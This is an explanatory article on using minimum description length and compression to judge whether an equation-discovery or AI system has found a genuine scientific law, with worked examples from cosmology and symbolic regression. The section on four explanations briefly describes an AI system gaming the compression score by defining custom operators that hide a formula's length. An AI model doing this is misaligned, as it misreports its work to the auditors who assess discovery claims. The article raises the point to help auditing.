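# Compression and minimum description length as evidence that an AI has found a scientific law

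## What it means for a law to compress data

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best hypothesis about a body of data is the one that allows the shortest full description of the data, including the length of the hypothesis itself. The reasoning is that any regularity in the data can be used to describe it in fewer symbols. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), a paper that goes back to a 1984 workshop, gives the example of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which summarize and compress the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations.

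Computers now search for such formulas. The Chinese news report *把公式画成“图”，AI自动发现固体材料本构定律* (陈, 2026) describes GraphED, a program that looks for one form of equation across several materials, with separate constants for each. From experimental data it produced equations for how alloy steel, lithium metal and oil-filled rubber respond to load, and its developers found them better than the older empirical models. The report's headline uses the word "laws", but whether a formula counts as a law depends on what its brevity and accuracy are evidence of.

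### From probabilities to code lengths

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) compares three sequences, each 10,000 binary digits long. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. It can also be compressed, but only to a fixed fraction of its length.

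To say how large that fraction is, one needs the link between probability and code length. A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible message. If the receiver is to know where one message stops and the next begins, no codeword may be the beginning of another. The code a = 0, b = 10, c = 11 meets this condition. Short codewords are scarce under it, because once 0 stands for a, every other codeword has to start with 1. The Kraft inequality puts the scarcity in exact form. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, then

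Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

Probabilities obey the same limit, since they cannot add up to more than 1. Every code therefore corresponds to a set of probabilities, P(x) = 2^(−L(x)), and for every set of probabilities there is a code with lengths

L(x) = −log₂ P(x),

rounded up to a whole bit. An outcome with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 costs 10. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In the lopsided sequence a 1 has probability 1/5 and costs about 2.32 bits, while a 0 costs about 0.32. The 2,000 ones and 8,000 zeros come to some 7,220 bits in place of 10,000.

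Short codewords are scarce, so a large saving is hard to get by luck. Of all sequences of a given length, a code can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) by k bits or more. For random data, the probability of saving 20 bits or more is less than one in a million. Grünwald notes that this holds only if the code is fixed before anyone sees the data. Afterwards, one can always invent a code in which the single digit 1 stands for exactly that data.

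### The two-part code

A two-part code is a message that first states a hypothesis and then uses it to encode the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present it as a message from Alice to Bob. Bob already has the inputs, such as the times of a set of measurements. Alice sends a hypothesis H, which takes L(H) bits. She then sends the measurements D, encoded using the probabilities that H gives them, which takes L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H) bits. She chooses the H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H).

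Suppose an instrument gives 100 readings, each a whole number from 0 to 1,023. With no hypothesis, all 1,024 values are equally likely, so each reading takes 10 bits to record and the whole table takes 1,000. Alice then finds a formula that she can state in 40 bits, and the true reading is always one of eight neighboring numbers around the formula's prediction. She needs only 3 bits per reading to record the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction, so the residuals take 300 bits in all. Her message, made up of the formula and the residuals, takes 340 bits, which is 660 fewer than the table takes without the formula.

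| What Alice sends | Hypothesis (bits) | Data given hypothesis (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readings alone | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A note that every reading is below 256 | 10 | 800 | 810 |
| The formula, then residuals | 40 | 300 | 340 |
| A polynomial with 100 coefficients, through every point | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The polynomial fits the data perfectly but doesn't compress them, because its coefficients take at least as many bits to describe as the data themselves. In practice, the coefficients would need more than the 10 bits each listed in the table. MDL guards against overfitting, the error of fitting accidents of the sample as if they were a pattern, by counting the bits needed to describe the hypothesis.

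Whether a formula compresses the data also depends on how much data there is. Alice sends the formula once, and it saves 7 bits on every reading. With five readings she would send 55 bits using the formula and 50 without it, so the formula shortens her message only if she has at least six readings. GraphED's shared equation works the same way, since its form is encoded once and each new material adds only its own constants.

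Real residuals rarely fall evenly over eight values. The usual assumption is that they follow a bell curve of width σ around the prediction f(x). Reuter and Olivetti de Franca (2026), in *Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty in equation discovery, give the resulting probability. For N readings the cost in nats is

L(D|H) = (1/2σ²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (N/2) ln(2πσ²),

plus a constant for the precision of the recording. With σ fixed, the formula with the smallest squared error gives the shortest data part, so ordinary least-squares fitting is already half of the calculation. The other half, the cost of a real formula with its symbols and constants, takes a longer count.

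Compression under a code fixed in advance is very strong evidence that the data contain some regularity, but much weaker evidence about what kind of regularity it is. At most one random table in 2^660 could be compressed by 660 bits, so a saving of that size rules out chance. Noting that every reading is below 256 saves 190 bits, which also rules out chance, but nobody would call that note a law, because the limit may only reflect a setting on the instrument.

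### Kolmogorov complexity and why practical MDL replaces it

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed giving every sequence of symbols a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 paper, defined the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. He later credited Solomonoff with the first publication and said he had reached similar conclusions independently (*Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory*, 1968). Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, turned the idea into a practical statistical method that chooses the model and parameters that minimize the number of digits needed to write down the observed data.

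The length of that shortest program is called Kolmogorov complexity. In principle it is the ideal measure of regularity, because a general programming language can express any pattern a computer can follow. Nobody can use it directly, for two reasons.

No program can compute, for every input, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. As Solomonoff pointed out, however long someone has searched a sequence without finding a pattern, another ten minutes might turn one up. The shortest length also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference is at most a constant, however long the data are, but that constant can be large. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of language to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, his own example, but it could be as large as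 Alice's entire 340-bit message.

Practical MDL therefore replaces the general language with a narrower one, fixed in advance, in which anyone can compute description lengths. Polynomials with coefficients of a stated precision are one such language. A narrower language cannot capture every regularity that the general one can. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a code based on polynomials would not compress them. The choice of language also affects which formulas count as simple.

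Grünwald defends the preference for short hypotheses as a strategy for learning from limited data, and rejects the reading that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Rissanen, who founded MDL, went further and held that the method needs no "true" distribution behind the data. By his account, then, MDL does not supply the argument needed to conclude that a short formula is a law of nature.

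### Searching for formulas

In ordinary regression a person chooses the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and a computer finds the best numbers for it. In symbolic regression the computer searches for the form as well. Most programs of this kind treat a formula as an expression tree, and *DeSyR* (2026) gives the usual definition: the leaves are variables or constants, and the internal nodes are operators. The distance in meters that a dropped object falls in t seconds is about 4.9 × t × t, which makes this tree:

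```
      ×
     / \
  4.9   ×
       / \
      t   t
```

The tree has five nodes, and node count is a common measure of complexity. The operator set is the list of symbols the program may use to build expressions. Multiplication is enough to write this law, but if the set also included squaring, the law would need only four nodes.

A search produces many candidates, and accuracy alone cannot rank them because a longer formula can nearly always fit better. Suppose that for the falling object a program returns a constant with one node, the five-node formula, and a fifteen-node formula with a slightly smaller error. Each is the most accurate at its size. These formulas form the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which any more accurate alternative is also more complex. *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression* (2025) points out that the formulas on the front are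 all good trade-offs, but the front does not rank them. Description length can rank them because it measures error and complexity in the same unit.

Researchers also test the finished formula on data withheld from the program. Good performance on these held-out data shows that the formula did more than memorize its sample. But if the held-out data come from the same range of conditions as the rest, the test shows little about how well the formula works outside that range.

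### Four explanations of a short, accurate formula

When an AI system returns a short, accurate formula, there are at least four possible explanations. The formula may reflect structure in the world. It may be a flexible fit, one of many expressions that could match the data about as well. The system may have recalled a known equation from its training text. Or the score used to judge the formula may have been gamed.

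Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, reports a clear case of a program finding structure in data. The data were 100,000 noiseless points from a formula withheld from the programs. A method that tries every formula up to a size limit returned y = θ₁θ₀^(x²), with θ₀ = 0.6065 and θ₁ = 0.3989. These values are very close to 1/√e and 1/√(2π), the constants of the standard bell curve, and with the exact constants the error fell to zero within machine precision. The method builds its candidates by rule, so it could not have recalled the formula from a textbook. Few real data sets are as large or as free of noise as this one.

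Some flexible formulas are short, which makes them harder to exclude than the 100-coefficient polynomial. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls it a basic difficulty of the field that many distinct equations can fit the same data. Grünwald recounts an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two formulas from the psychology of perception, Stevens' y = ax^b and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b), each with two adjustable constants. The researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula, with noise, and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens' formula, the wrong one, fitted better in 67% of the trials.

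Recall became a serious possibility when language models began to propose equations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that standard tests often contain famous equations that the models have probably read. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), the language model Qwen3-32B exactly recovered 31 of 120 equations in a collection of physics formulas, which the researchers took as a sign of recall. A capable search would also recover equations exactly, so exact recovery doesn't show whether a model recalled them. A more telling test hides a law that goes beyond the textbook version, as *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did with the Beer–Lambert law on the absorption of light. All fourteen language models recovered the published form, and none found the full hidden law. Recall would produce this result, but so would a search that stopped at the dominant term.

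A system can game a compression score without finding a law or fitting a pattern well. If it can add symbols to its own operator set, it can define one symbol to stand for a page of algebra. The formula's expression tree then shrinks to one or two nodes, though the formula contains as much information as before. The extreme case is Grünwald's code, which represents data already seen with a single digit.

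These explanations have very different consequences for someone auditing a claim of discovery. If a formula captures structure, an engineer can cautiously extend it to new conditions, but should not trust a flexible fit outside the range of its data. A recalled equation may be true without being a discovery, and a gamed score is not evidence about the data. Because the formula and its score can look the same in all four cases, the auditor also needs to know how the system got them.

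Accurate prediction does not show that a system has found the right mechanism. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tested AI systems in simulated worlds with altered physics. When drag was altered, the systems often predicted well with the wrong mechanism. When gravity was altered, they often identified the change but could not produce stable predictions. The researchers had completed only part of their planned runs, so how often either result occurs is uncertain.

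*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) notes that AI systems can generate candidates faster than experts can review them, which makes an automatic grade attractive. Mao and Zou (2026), in *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*, tried one on 252 relations that their company's discovery program had accepted. For each relation, they divided the number of bits needed to encode the data without it by the number needed with it. All eight relations with a ratio above 1.5 were known laws or exact identities. The ratio was about 1 for 216 relations (86%), and Mao and Zou concluded that these compress nothing.

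That conclusion is too strong. Their count records each reading to a millionth of the data's typical spread, which takes about 22 bits. A relation that accounts for 90% of the variance saves about 1.7 of those bits, so its compression ratio is barely above 1. Over 1,000 readings, however, it saves some 1,700 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to state the formula. Similarly, if Alice's instrument recorded 20 further digits of noise per reading, her ratio would fall from 2.9 to 1.3, but she would still save 660 bits. An auditor should ask for the number of bits saved and the precision the developers used to count them.

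## Counting the bits in a formula

How many bits a formula saves depends on how we count the bits needed to describe the formula itself. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) sets out one such count in full, devised for the exhaustive search program that recovered the bell curve. The count covers the form of the equation, its constants and the residuals, all measured in nats.

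### The residuals and the form

The residuals cost −ln P(D|H), as in any two-part code. When each measurement yᵢ has its own known uncertainty σᵢ, the bell-curve formula for this cost becomes

½ Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/σᵢ² + ½ Σ ln(2πσᵢ²).

The second sum is the same for every formula, so it cancels when one compares two formulas on the same data.

To send the form of the equation, Alice writes its expression tree as a list. She starts at the top, follows the left branch down to its end, and then goes back to the nearest unvisited branch. With multiplication as the only operator, θ₀x² becomes ×, θ, ×, x, x. Bob can rebuild the tree from the list because every operator takes a fixed number of arguments (two for ×).

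If the list has k entries and the formula uses n distinct symbols, there are n^k possible lists, and picking out one takes k ln n nats. The list for θ₀x² has five entries and three distinct symbols, so it takes 5 ln 3 = 5.49 nats. The symbol θ stands for any adjustable constant, so a formula with two constants uses it twice. Each whole number c that appears when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 2 when x + x becomes 2x, adds ln c nats.

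This code gives every symbol a codeword of the same length, although a more efficient one would give common operators shorter codewords. It also assumes that Bob already knows which symbols the formula uses. If Alice had to tell him which ones, from a set of eight, there would be 56 ways to choose three symbols and 70 ways to choose four. Either choice would add about 4 nats to her message, so leaving this out barely affects a comparison between formulas of similar size.

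### How precisely to state a constant

Alice can send a fitted constant to any number of decimal places, but each one takes more bits. If she rounds the constant, she sends fewer digits, but her formula fits the data slightly worse and the residuals take more bits. The best precision minimizes the total number of bits for the constant and the residuals.

Alice rounds the best-fitting value θ̂ to a whole number of steps of size Δ. Sending the number of steps takes ln(|θ̂|/Δ) nats, and sending the sign takes another ln 2. A smaller Δ makes this part of the message longer.

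The damage from rounding depends on how quickly the fit worsens as the constant moves away from θ̂. The Fisher information, I, measures this. It is the curvature (the second derivative) of the residual cost at its minimum, so moving the constant by a small distance d adds about ½Id² nats. A large I means that the data determine the constant tightly. In simple cases the standard error of the constant is 1/√I. The best step size follows in four steps:

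1. The rounding error d can fall anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 with equal probability, so the average of d² is Δ²/12.
2. On average, rounding therefore adds IΔ²/24 nats to the residuals.
3. The costs that depend on Δ are IΔ²/24 − ln Δ.
4. The derivative of this expression, IΔ/12 − 1/Δ, is zero when Δ = √(12/I).

The best step is about 3.5 standard errors wide, which is surprisingly coarse. With this step size, the number of steps and the sign together cost ln|θ̂| + ½ ln I − ½ ln 3. For a formula with p constants, the whole description length is

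L(D) = −ln P(D|θ̂) + k ln n + Σⱼ ln cⱼ + Σᵢ (ln|θ̂ᵢ| + ½ ln Iᵢᵢ) − (p/2) ln 3,

where Iᵢᵢ is the curvature for the i-th constant. If a constant is smaller than one step, the data cannot distinguish it from zero. The program then sets it to zero, recalculates the residual cost and counts one constant fewer.

Bob could not decode a message of this length. He would need to know the step size, which depends on I, and the formula does not count the nats needed to send it. The formula also leaves out the rounding loss, which is half a nat per constant at the best step size. The length it assigns to whole numbers is too short as well. A length of ln m nats for the number m corresponds to a probability of 1/m, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, whereas the Kraft inequality allows a total of at most 1.

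With a real code, Bob must be able to tell where each number ends. A simple code in Grünwald's tutorial takes 2 log₂ m + 1 bits to encode a number m. For the number 6, that is about 4.3 nats, compared with ln 6 ≈ 1.8 nats. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that their count is a lower bound, and they left out the correction because it depends on the choice of code. These omissions largely cancel when comparing formulas with the same number of constants. They matter more to an auditor who wants to know how many bits a formula saves in total.

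### Two formulas for the expansion of the universe

Bartlett and colleagues applied the count to 32 measurements of the universe's expansion rate at different times in the past. The measurements come from "cosmic chronometers", populations of stars that age predictably enough to serve as clocks. Here x is the factor by which the universe has grown since the light left those stars, and y is the square of the expansion rate. In standard cosmology, y is proportional to the density of the universe. Matter was x³ times denser when distances were x times smaller, while the density of dark energy stays constant, so the standard law is y = θ₀ + θ₁x³.

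The program went through 5.2 million formulas with up to ten nodes, built from a set of eight symbols. The formula with the shortest description was y = θ₀x², and the standard law ranked 39th.

| Cost in nats | θ₀x² | θ₀ + θ₁x³ | Extra cost of the standard law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals | 8.36 | 7.28 | −1.08 |
| Function | 5.49 | 12.48 | 6.99 |
| Constants | 2.53 | 3.76 | 1.23 |
| Total | 16.39 | 23.51 | 7.12 |

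(The columns miss their totals by 0.01 or 0.02 because of rounding.)

Encoding the function θ₀x² takes the 5 ln 3 nats worked out above. Its one constant has a best-fit value of 3,883.44, and the 2.53 nats used to encode it imply a standard error of about 180 and a step size of about 620. Alice would therefore send the number 6, and Bob would read the constant as roughly 3,700. That is almost one standard error too low, so the residuals would take a little under half a nat more to encode.

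The standard law has nine nodes, because the program built x³ by multiplying three x's together. It uses four distinct symbols (+, ×, θ and x), so encoding its form takes 9 ln 4 = 12.48 nats. Writing the cube as a power reduces the tree to seven nodes but adds a fifth symbol and ln 3 nats for the exponent. The total is then 7 ln 5 + ln 3 = 12.36 nats, and the law moves up only one place, to 38th.

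The standard law fits the data better by 1.08 nats, but encoding its second constant takes slightly more than that, so the two formulas are almost level on fit and constants together. Nearly all of the 7.12-nat gap comes from encoding the functions. The standard law has four additional nodes, which take ln 4 nats each, or 5.55 nats in total. Its fourth symbol adds the other 1.44 nats, because it raises the code length of each of the first five nodes from ln 3 to ln 4.

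The residual terms are so small that they must leave out the sum of ln(2πσᵢ²), so the totals are useful only for comparing formulas. Each residual term is then half the sum of the squared errors, with each error measured in units of its uncertainty. Both formulas score below the 15 or 16 expected for 32 measurements, so they fit more closely than the stated uncertainties suggest, and those uncertainties may be too large. If they were reduced to match the actual errors, the standard law's advantage on the residuals would roughly double, to 2 nats, but it would still have the longer description.

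### Other ways to charge for complexity

Statisticians often use simpler scores that charge only for the number of constants. Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, define the two best known as follows, for p constants and N measurements:

- Akaike information criterion: AIC = −2 ln P(D|θ̂) + 2p
- Bayesian information criterion: BIC = −2 ln P(D|θ̂) + p ln N

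A lower score is better in both cases. AIC tends to choose formulas that are too complex when there are few data, so statisticians also use a corrected version that adds 2p(p + 1)/(N − p − 1). Applied to the residual costs above, the criteria give these scores:

| Score | θ₀x² | θ₀ + θ₁x³ |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 18.72 | 18.56 |
| Corrected AIC | 18.85 | 18.97 |
| BIC | 20.19 | 21.49 |
| Twice the description length | 32.78 | 47.02 |

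The standard law is slightly ahead on AIC and slightly behind on corrected AIC. On BIC it is behind by 1.30, or 0.65 nats after halving. Only the description length separates the formulas widely, because it is the only criterion that includes a term for their form.

The fifth formula in the ranking, x²(θ₀ + x), shows why such a penalty is useful. Adding x to a constant near 3,900 changes almost nothing, and the residuals again take 8.36 nats to encode. This formula and θ₀x² each have one constant, and their AIC and BIC are the same. But its description is 4.21 nats longer than that of θ₀x², because the unnecessary addition requires two more nodes and a fourth symbol.

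BIC and description length are nevertheless closely related. If the measurements are equally informative, the Fisher information I grows in proportion to N, so the term ½ ln I contributes ½ ln N for each constant. This is half of the BIC penalty, but BIC also doubles the log-likelihood. As N grows, the two criteria therefore penalize constants at the same rate, while the part of the description length that encodes the formula's form stays fixed.

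AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program that looks for symmetries in the data, also uses description length, but it records every real number to the same precision, 2⁻³⁰. At that precision the constant 3,883.44 takes about 42 bits, or 29 nats, while Bartlett and colleagues assign it 2.53 nats. They object that the fixed precision is arbitrary and heavily penalizes real numbers compared with whole numbers and fractions. The number of bits also depends on the units. Converting the expansion rate from kilometers to meters per second multiplies the constant by a million and adds 20 bits. If the step size is taken from the Fisher information, it grows by the same factor as the constant, so the description length does not change.

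PySR, another popular program, can choose a formula from the Pareto front by a score that measures how much the logarithm of the error falls for each added node. Bartlett and colleagues find little justification for this in information theory. One difficulty is that the score does not depend on the amount of data. Suppose an additional node reduces the mean squared error by 10%. If the noise level has to be estimated from the residuals, the node shortens the description of the data by about 0.5 nats for 10 measurements and about 527 nats for 10,000. In a formula with four symbols, it takes 1.4 nats to describe the node, so the node is worth adding only in the second case, but PySR's score is the same in both.

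### Codes that do not state the constants

Two-part codes are somewhat wasteful because they set aside a separate message for the same data under every possible value of the constants, although Alice sends only the shortest. Two other codes avoid this by leaving the constants out of the message.

The first is the normalized maximum likelihood code. For a given form of equation, one takes every data set D′ that could have occurred and finds the probability it has under its own best-fitting constants. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so one divides by their sum:

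P_NML(D) = P(D|θ̂(D)) / Σ P(D′|θ̂(D′)).

Suppose a coin with an unknown bias is tossed twice. The bias that best fits each outcome gives two heads a probability of 1, two tails a probability of 1, and each order of one head and one tail a probability of 1/4. These four probabilities add up to 2.5. Dividing by this sum gives two heads a probability of 0.4, which corresponds to a code length of 0.92 nats.

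The logarithm of the sum is the equation's parametric complexity, which measures how many different data sets the equation could fit well. Two equations with the same number of constants can have different parametric complexities. According to Grünwald, Stevens' formula can match more patterns than Fechner's, which explains how it could so often fit Fechner's own data better. For every data set, the code is longer than the one using the best constants chosen in hindsight by exactly the parametric complexity, and no other code can guarantee a smaller excess.

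The sum is often impractical to compute. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (Dowty, 2018) gives the example of a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, where 100 observations would require about 10³⁰ terms. For measurements that can take any value, the sum becomes an integral, which is often infinite unless one restricts or weights the constants. Researchers therefore tend to use approximations based on the Fisher information. The code also covers only one form of equation at a time, so a search through millions of forms still needs a term like k ln n to encode the choice of form.

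The second alternative is the prequential code, which turns compression into a series of predictions. Alice and Bob each fit the constants to the data sent so far and use them to predict the next measurement. Alice encodes that measurement using the probability the prediction gave it, and once Bob has decoded it, both refit before the next prediction. Alice never has to send the constants, because Bob can work them out himself. An equation with too many constants predicts poorly early on, when there are few data to fit, and this makes the message longer.

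Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, warn against predicting data such as coin tosses with the raw best fit to the earlier data. After one head, the best-fitting coin always lands heads, so a tail would have probability zero and an infinite code length. They suggest estimating the chance of heads as (heads so far + ½)/(tosses so far + 1). Two heads in a row then have probability ½ × ¾ = 0.375 and a code length of 0.98 nats, close to the 0.92 nats under the normalized code.

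### Why saved bits are evidence

A code fixed in advance rarely saves many bits on random data, and a similar limit holds whatever process produced the data. Let P be the true probability distribution of the data D, and let Q be the distribution that corresponds to some other code. The ideal code for P takes −log₂ P(D) bits. If Q was fixed before anyone saw the data, the probability that its code is at least k bits shorter than the ideal code is at most 2^(−k).

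The proof takes only a few lines. The code for Q is at least k bits shorter exactly when

P(D) ≤ 2^(−k) Q(D).

Summing both sides over all the data sets for which this is true gives the probability of such a saving on the left. The right side is at most 2^(−k) times the sum of Q over all data sets, and that sum cannot exceed 1, so the probability is at most 2^(−k). Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, calls this the no-hypercompression inequality.

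The inequality also covers a search through many formulas. A two-part code assigns each data set D the largest value of 2^(−L(H)) P(D|H) over all hypotheses H. Grünwald and Roos show that these values add up to at most 1, because the largest term for each data set cannot exceed the sum over all hypotheses. Alice may therefore try millions of formulas and keep the best. If she gave equal codewords to 5.2 million of them, each codeword would be 22.3 bits long, and a formula would shorten her message only if it saved more than that on the data.

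To use the inequality as a test, an auditor supposes that some distribution P produced the data, then compares the full length of the new message, including the formula, with the length of the data alone when encoded using P. The second length leaves out the description of P, because the inequality concerns how the data arose and nobody has to send P. If the new message is 20 bits shorter, then either P is false or something with a probability below one in a million has happened.

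The 7.12-nat gap between the two cosmological formulas can't be used in the inequality to test the standard law, because that law's total of 23.51 nats includes 16.24 for stating its form and constants. Converting the gap to 10.3 bits, and then to a probability of 2^(−10.3), or about 1 in 1,240, is therefore not a valid test. The correct comparison is with the standard law's residuals alone, which take 7.28 nats with the best-fitting constants. The complete message for θ₀x² takes 16.39 nats, which is 9.11 more, so it provides no evidence against the standard law with those constants. The reverse comparison provides no evidence against θ₀x² either, since its residuals take 8.36 nats and the standard law's complete message takes 23.51. Including the items left out of the count would only make both messages longer.

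Desmond also converts the gap into a ratio of 1,240, but he interprets it as the ratio of the two formulas' probabilities given the data. He shows that a formula's description length is approximately the negative logarithm of that probability, provided that the formula's prior probability shrinks with every node according to k ln n. Under that assumption, θ₀x² is 1,240 times as probable as the standard law. The k ln n terms, which don't depend on the measurements, produce a factor of about 1,080. The fit and the constants contribute the remaining factor of about 1.15.

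## How the choice of notation and prior decides what counts as simple

Nearly all of the gap between the two cosmological formulas comes from the way Bartlett and colleagues write formulas down. Using other symbols, or shorter codewords for the common ones, would change the gap even with the same measurements. A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity limits how much the gap can change, but the limit is too loose to help with 32 measurements.

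### The invariance theorem

Let K_A(D) be the length of the shortest program in language A that prints the data D, and let K_B(D) be the same for language B. If both are general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that, for every D,

|K_A(D) − K_B(D)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for A written in B, which is a program that runs A programs. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest A program for D gives a B program that prints D, so K_B(D) exceeds K_A(D) by at most the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for B written in A bounds the difference in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, and neither interpreter depends on the data.

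Moving from A to B can lengthen the better hypothesis by c bits and shorten its rival by c bits, so the theorem guarantees their order only if the gap between them exceeds 2c. If c is 200 bits, which is within the range Kolmogorov expected, the gap has to exceed 400 bits. The gap between θ₀x² and the standard law is 10.3 bits. A formula that saved 0.1 bits more per measurement than its rival would need more than 4,000 measurements for the gap to exceed 400 bits. Grünwald concludes that on small samples the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

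Expression trees lack even this guarantee, because they cannot define something once and reuse it. With multiplication alone, x¹⁰ takes ten x's and nine multiplication signs, or 19 ln 2 = 13.2 nats. With a power operator, it takes three nodes, or 3 ln 3 + ln 10 = 5.6 nats. The difference grows without limit as the exponent rises, so no constant bounds it. For x³, however, multiplication is shorter, taking 3.5 nats compared with 4.4 for the power operator.

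### One law in several notations

Replacing repeated multiplication with a power operator moved the standard law up only one place in the ranking on cosmic chronometer data. Bartlett and colleagues also ranked formulas on Pantheon+, a catalog of 1,590 supernovae whose brightness indicates their distance, and there the same change moved the law from 37th place to 34th. The change saves only 0.11 nats, so three other formulas must have had totals within 0.11 nats of the law's, and exact places mean little when totals are this close.

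Other operators would matter more. The table gives the law's description length on the chronometer data in four notations, two of which Bartlett and colleagues did not use.

| Notation for θ₀ + θ₁x³ | Nodes | Distinct symbols | Form (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated multiplication | 9 | 4 | 12.48 | 23.51 |
| Power operator | 7 | 5 | 12.36 | 23.40 |
| Cube operator | 6 | 5 | 9.66 | 20.69 |
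| Special operator F(a, b, x) = a + bx³ | 4 | 3 | 4.39 | 15.43 |

A cube operator would bring the standard law's total close to the 20.60 of the original fifth-place formula. A squaring operator would not help the winner, θ₀x², because its form would take 4 ln 4 = 5.55 nats instead of 5.49. With the special operator F, the standard law's total is almost one nat lower than the winner's 16.39, although its fit and constants are unchanged.

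F looks like cheating because the count does not include the operator list. If Alice had to explain F to Bob, the definition would add about 12.48 nats and bring her total to about 27.9. But each use of F saves 8.08 nats, so defining F would reduce her total if she needed it in two different formulas. A symbol that many formulas share can therefore shorten the whole description, whereas a symbol invented for one formula only moves length into the operator list, where it is not counted (a later section examines this exploit).

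No operator set is neutral. Bartlett and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst's knowledge of the field and the data. Their eight symbols include subtraction and the reciprocal, which one can build from the others. Including them shortens any formula that uses them.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about ordinary words in the 1940s. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first examined after t.

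Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a speaker treats as basic. The definition of "grue" contains a date if "green" and "blue" are basic. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before t and green otherwise. A speaker who learned "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, which puts the date in the definition of "green". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that induction requires a distinction between projectible and non-projectible predicates. A projectible predicate is one that people may extend from observed cases to new ones.

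Such a formula is easy to build. Let g(x) equal x² over the range that the chronometers cover and x³ beyond it. If g is one of the available operators, θ₀g(x) has four nodes and four distinct symbols, and its form takes 5.55 nats to describe. With the same constant, it fits every measurement exactly as well as θ₀x². The description length of θ₀x² is therefore only 0.05 nats shorter, although the two formulas make very different predictions outside the range of the data.

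Some replies exclude the odd predicates. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers excluding them because they refer to a time or place, because they need a definition, or because they pick out unnatural properties. Banning predicates that refer to times would exclude too much, because, as Swoyer (2003) points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility*, "within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" is a respectable concept in cosmology. Whether a predicate needs a definition depends on which words one starts with, as "bleen" shows.

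Naturalness is more promising for formulas, because an operator may correspond to something physical. The cube in the standard law does, since matter thins out as the volume of the universe grows. Swoyer thinks any inductive inference needs some restriction on the hypotheses, and projectible concepts are one way to provide it. But an auditor who accepts the cube because of its physical meaning is arguing for the law from physics rather than from the number of bits.

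Another reply is to fix the language before seeing the data. This stops anyone from tailoring symbols to the measurements, and the no-hypercompression inequality then applies in full. An auditor could allow eight notations if Alice uses 3 bits to name the one she chose. But someone could also have fixed a language containing g in advance. The compression it achieved would be valid evidence of a regularity within the measured range, but the inequality gives no reason to prefer either x² or x³ beyond that range.

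More data would eventually settle many disputes over notation, because every measurement on which two formulas disagree adds to the difference in fit. A few precise measurements outside the present range would separate θ₀x² from θ₀g(x), but they would not rule out a new version of g that changes at the edge of the extended range. More data can therefore decide only between formulas that disagree somewhere people have measured.

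Goodman's own answer was that "green" is more entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this does not solve the riddle. One worry is that a word's history may be an accident of language. But the success of "green" is more than habit, because many grue-like predicates have change dates that have already passed, and predictions based on them would have failed. Some equation-discovery programs apply a similar idea to mathematics by learning from existing equations which combinations of symbols to expect.

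### Priors over formulas

Grünwald rejects the charge that MDL is arbitrary, because it doesn't permit just any code. For a finite number of equation forms, the normalized maximum likelihood code (where it is defined) gives lengths that don't depend on how the constants are written. He concedes that some subjectivity returns when the number of forms is infinite, though much less than if any code were allowed. This applies to symbolic regression, which has infinitely many possible formulas and needs some code for choosing among them.

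A code for formulas is also a prior, because the length it gives each formula corresponds to a probability assigned before any data arrive. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, worked out the prior implied by a version of their description length. Each node divides a formula's probability by n, the number of distinct symbols, and each adjustable constant multiplies it by about 0.42. Guimera (2024) sees an advantage in the Bayesian approach because it requires researchers to state such assumptions openly, whereas standard symbolic regression penalizes complexity by rules of thumb.

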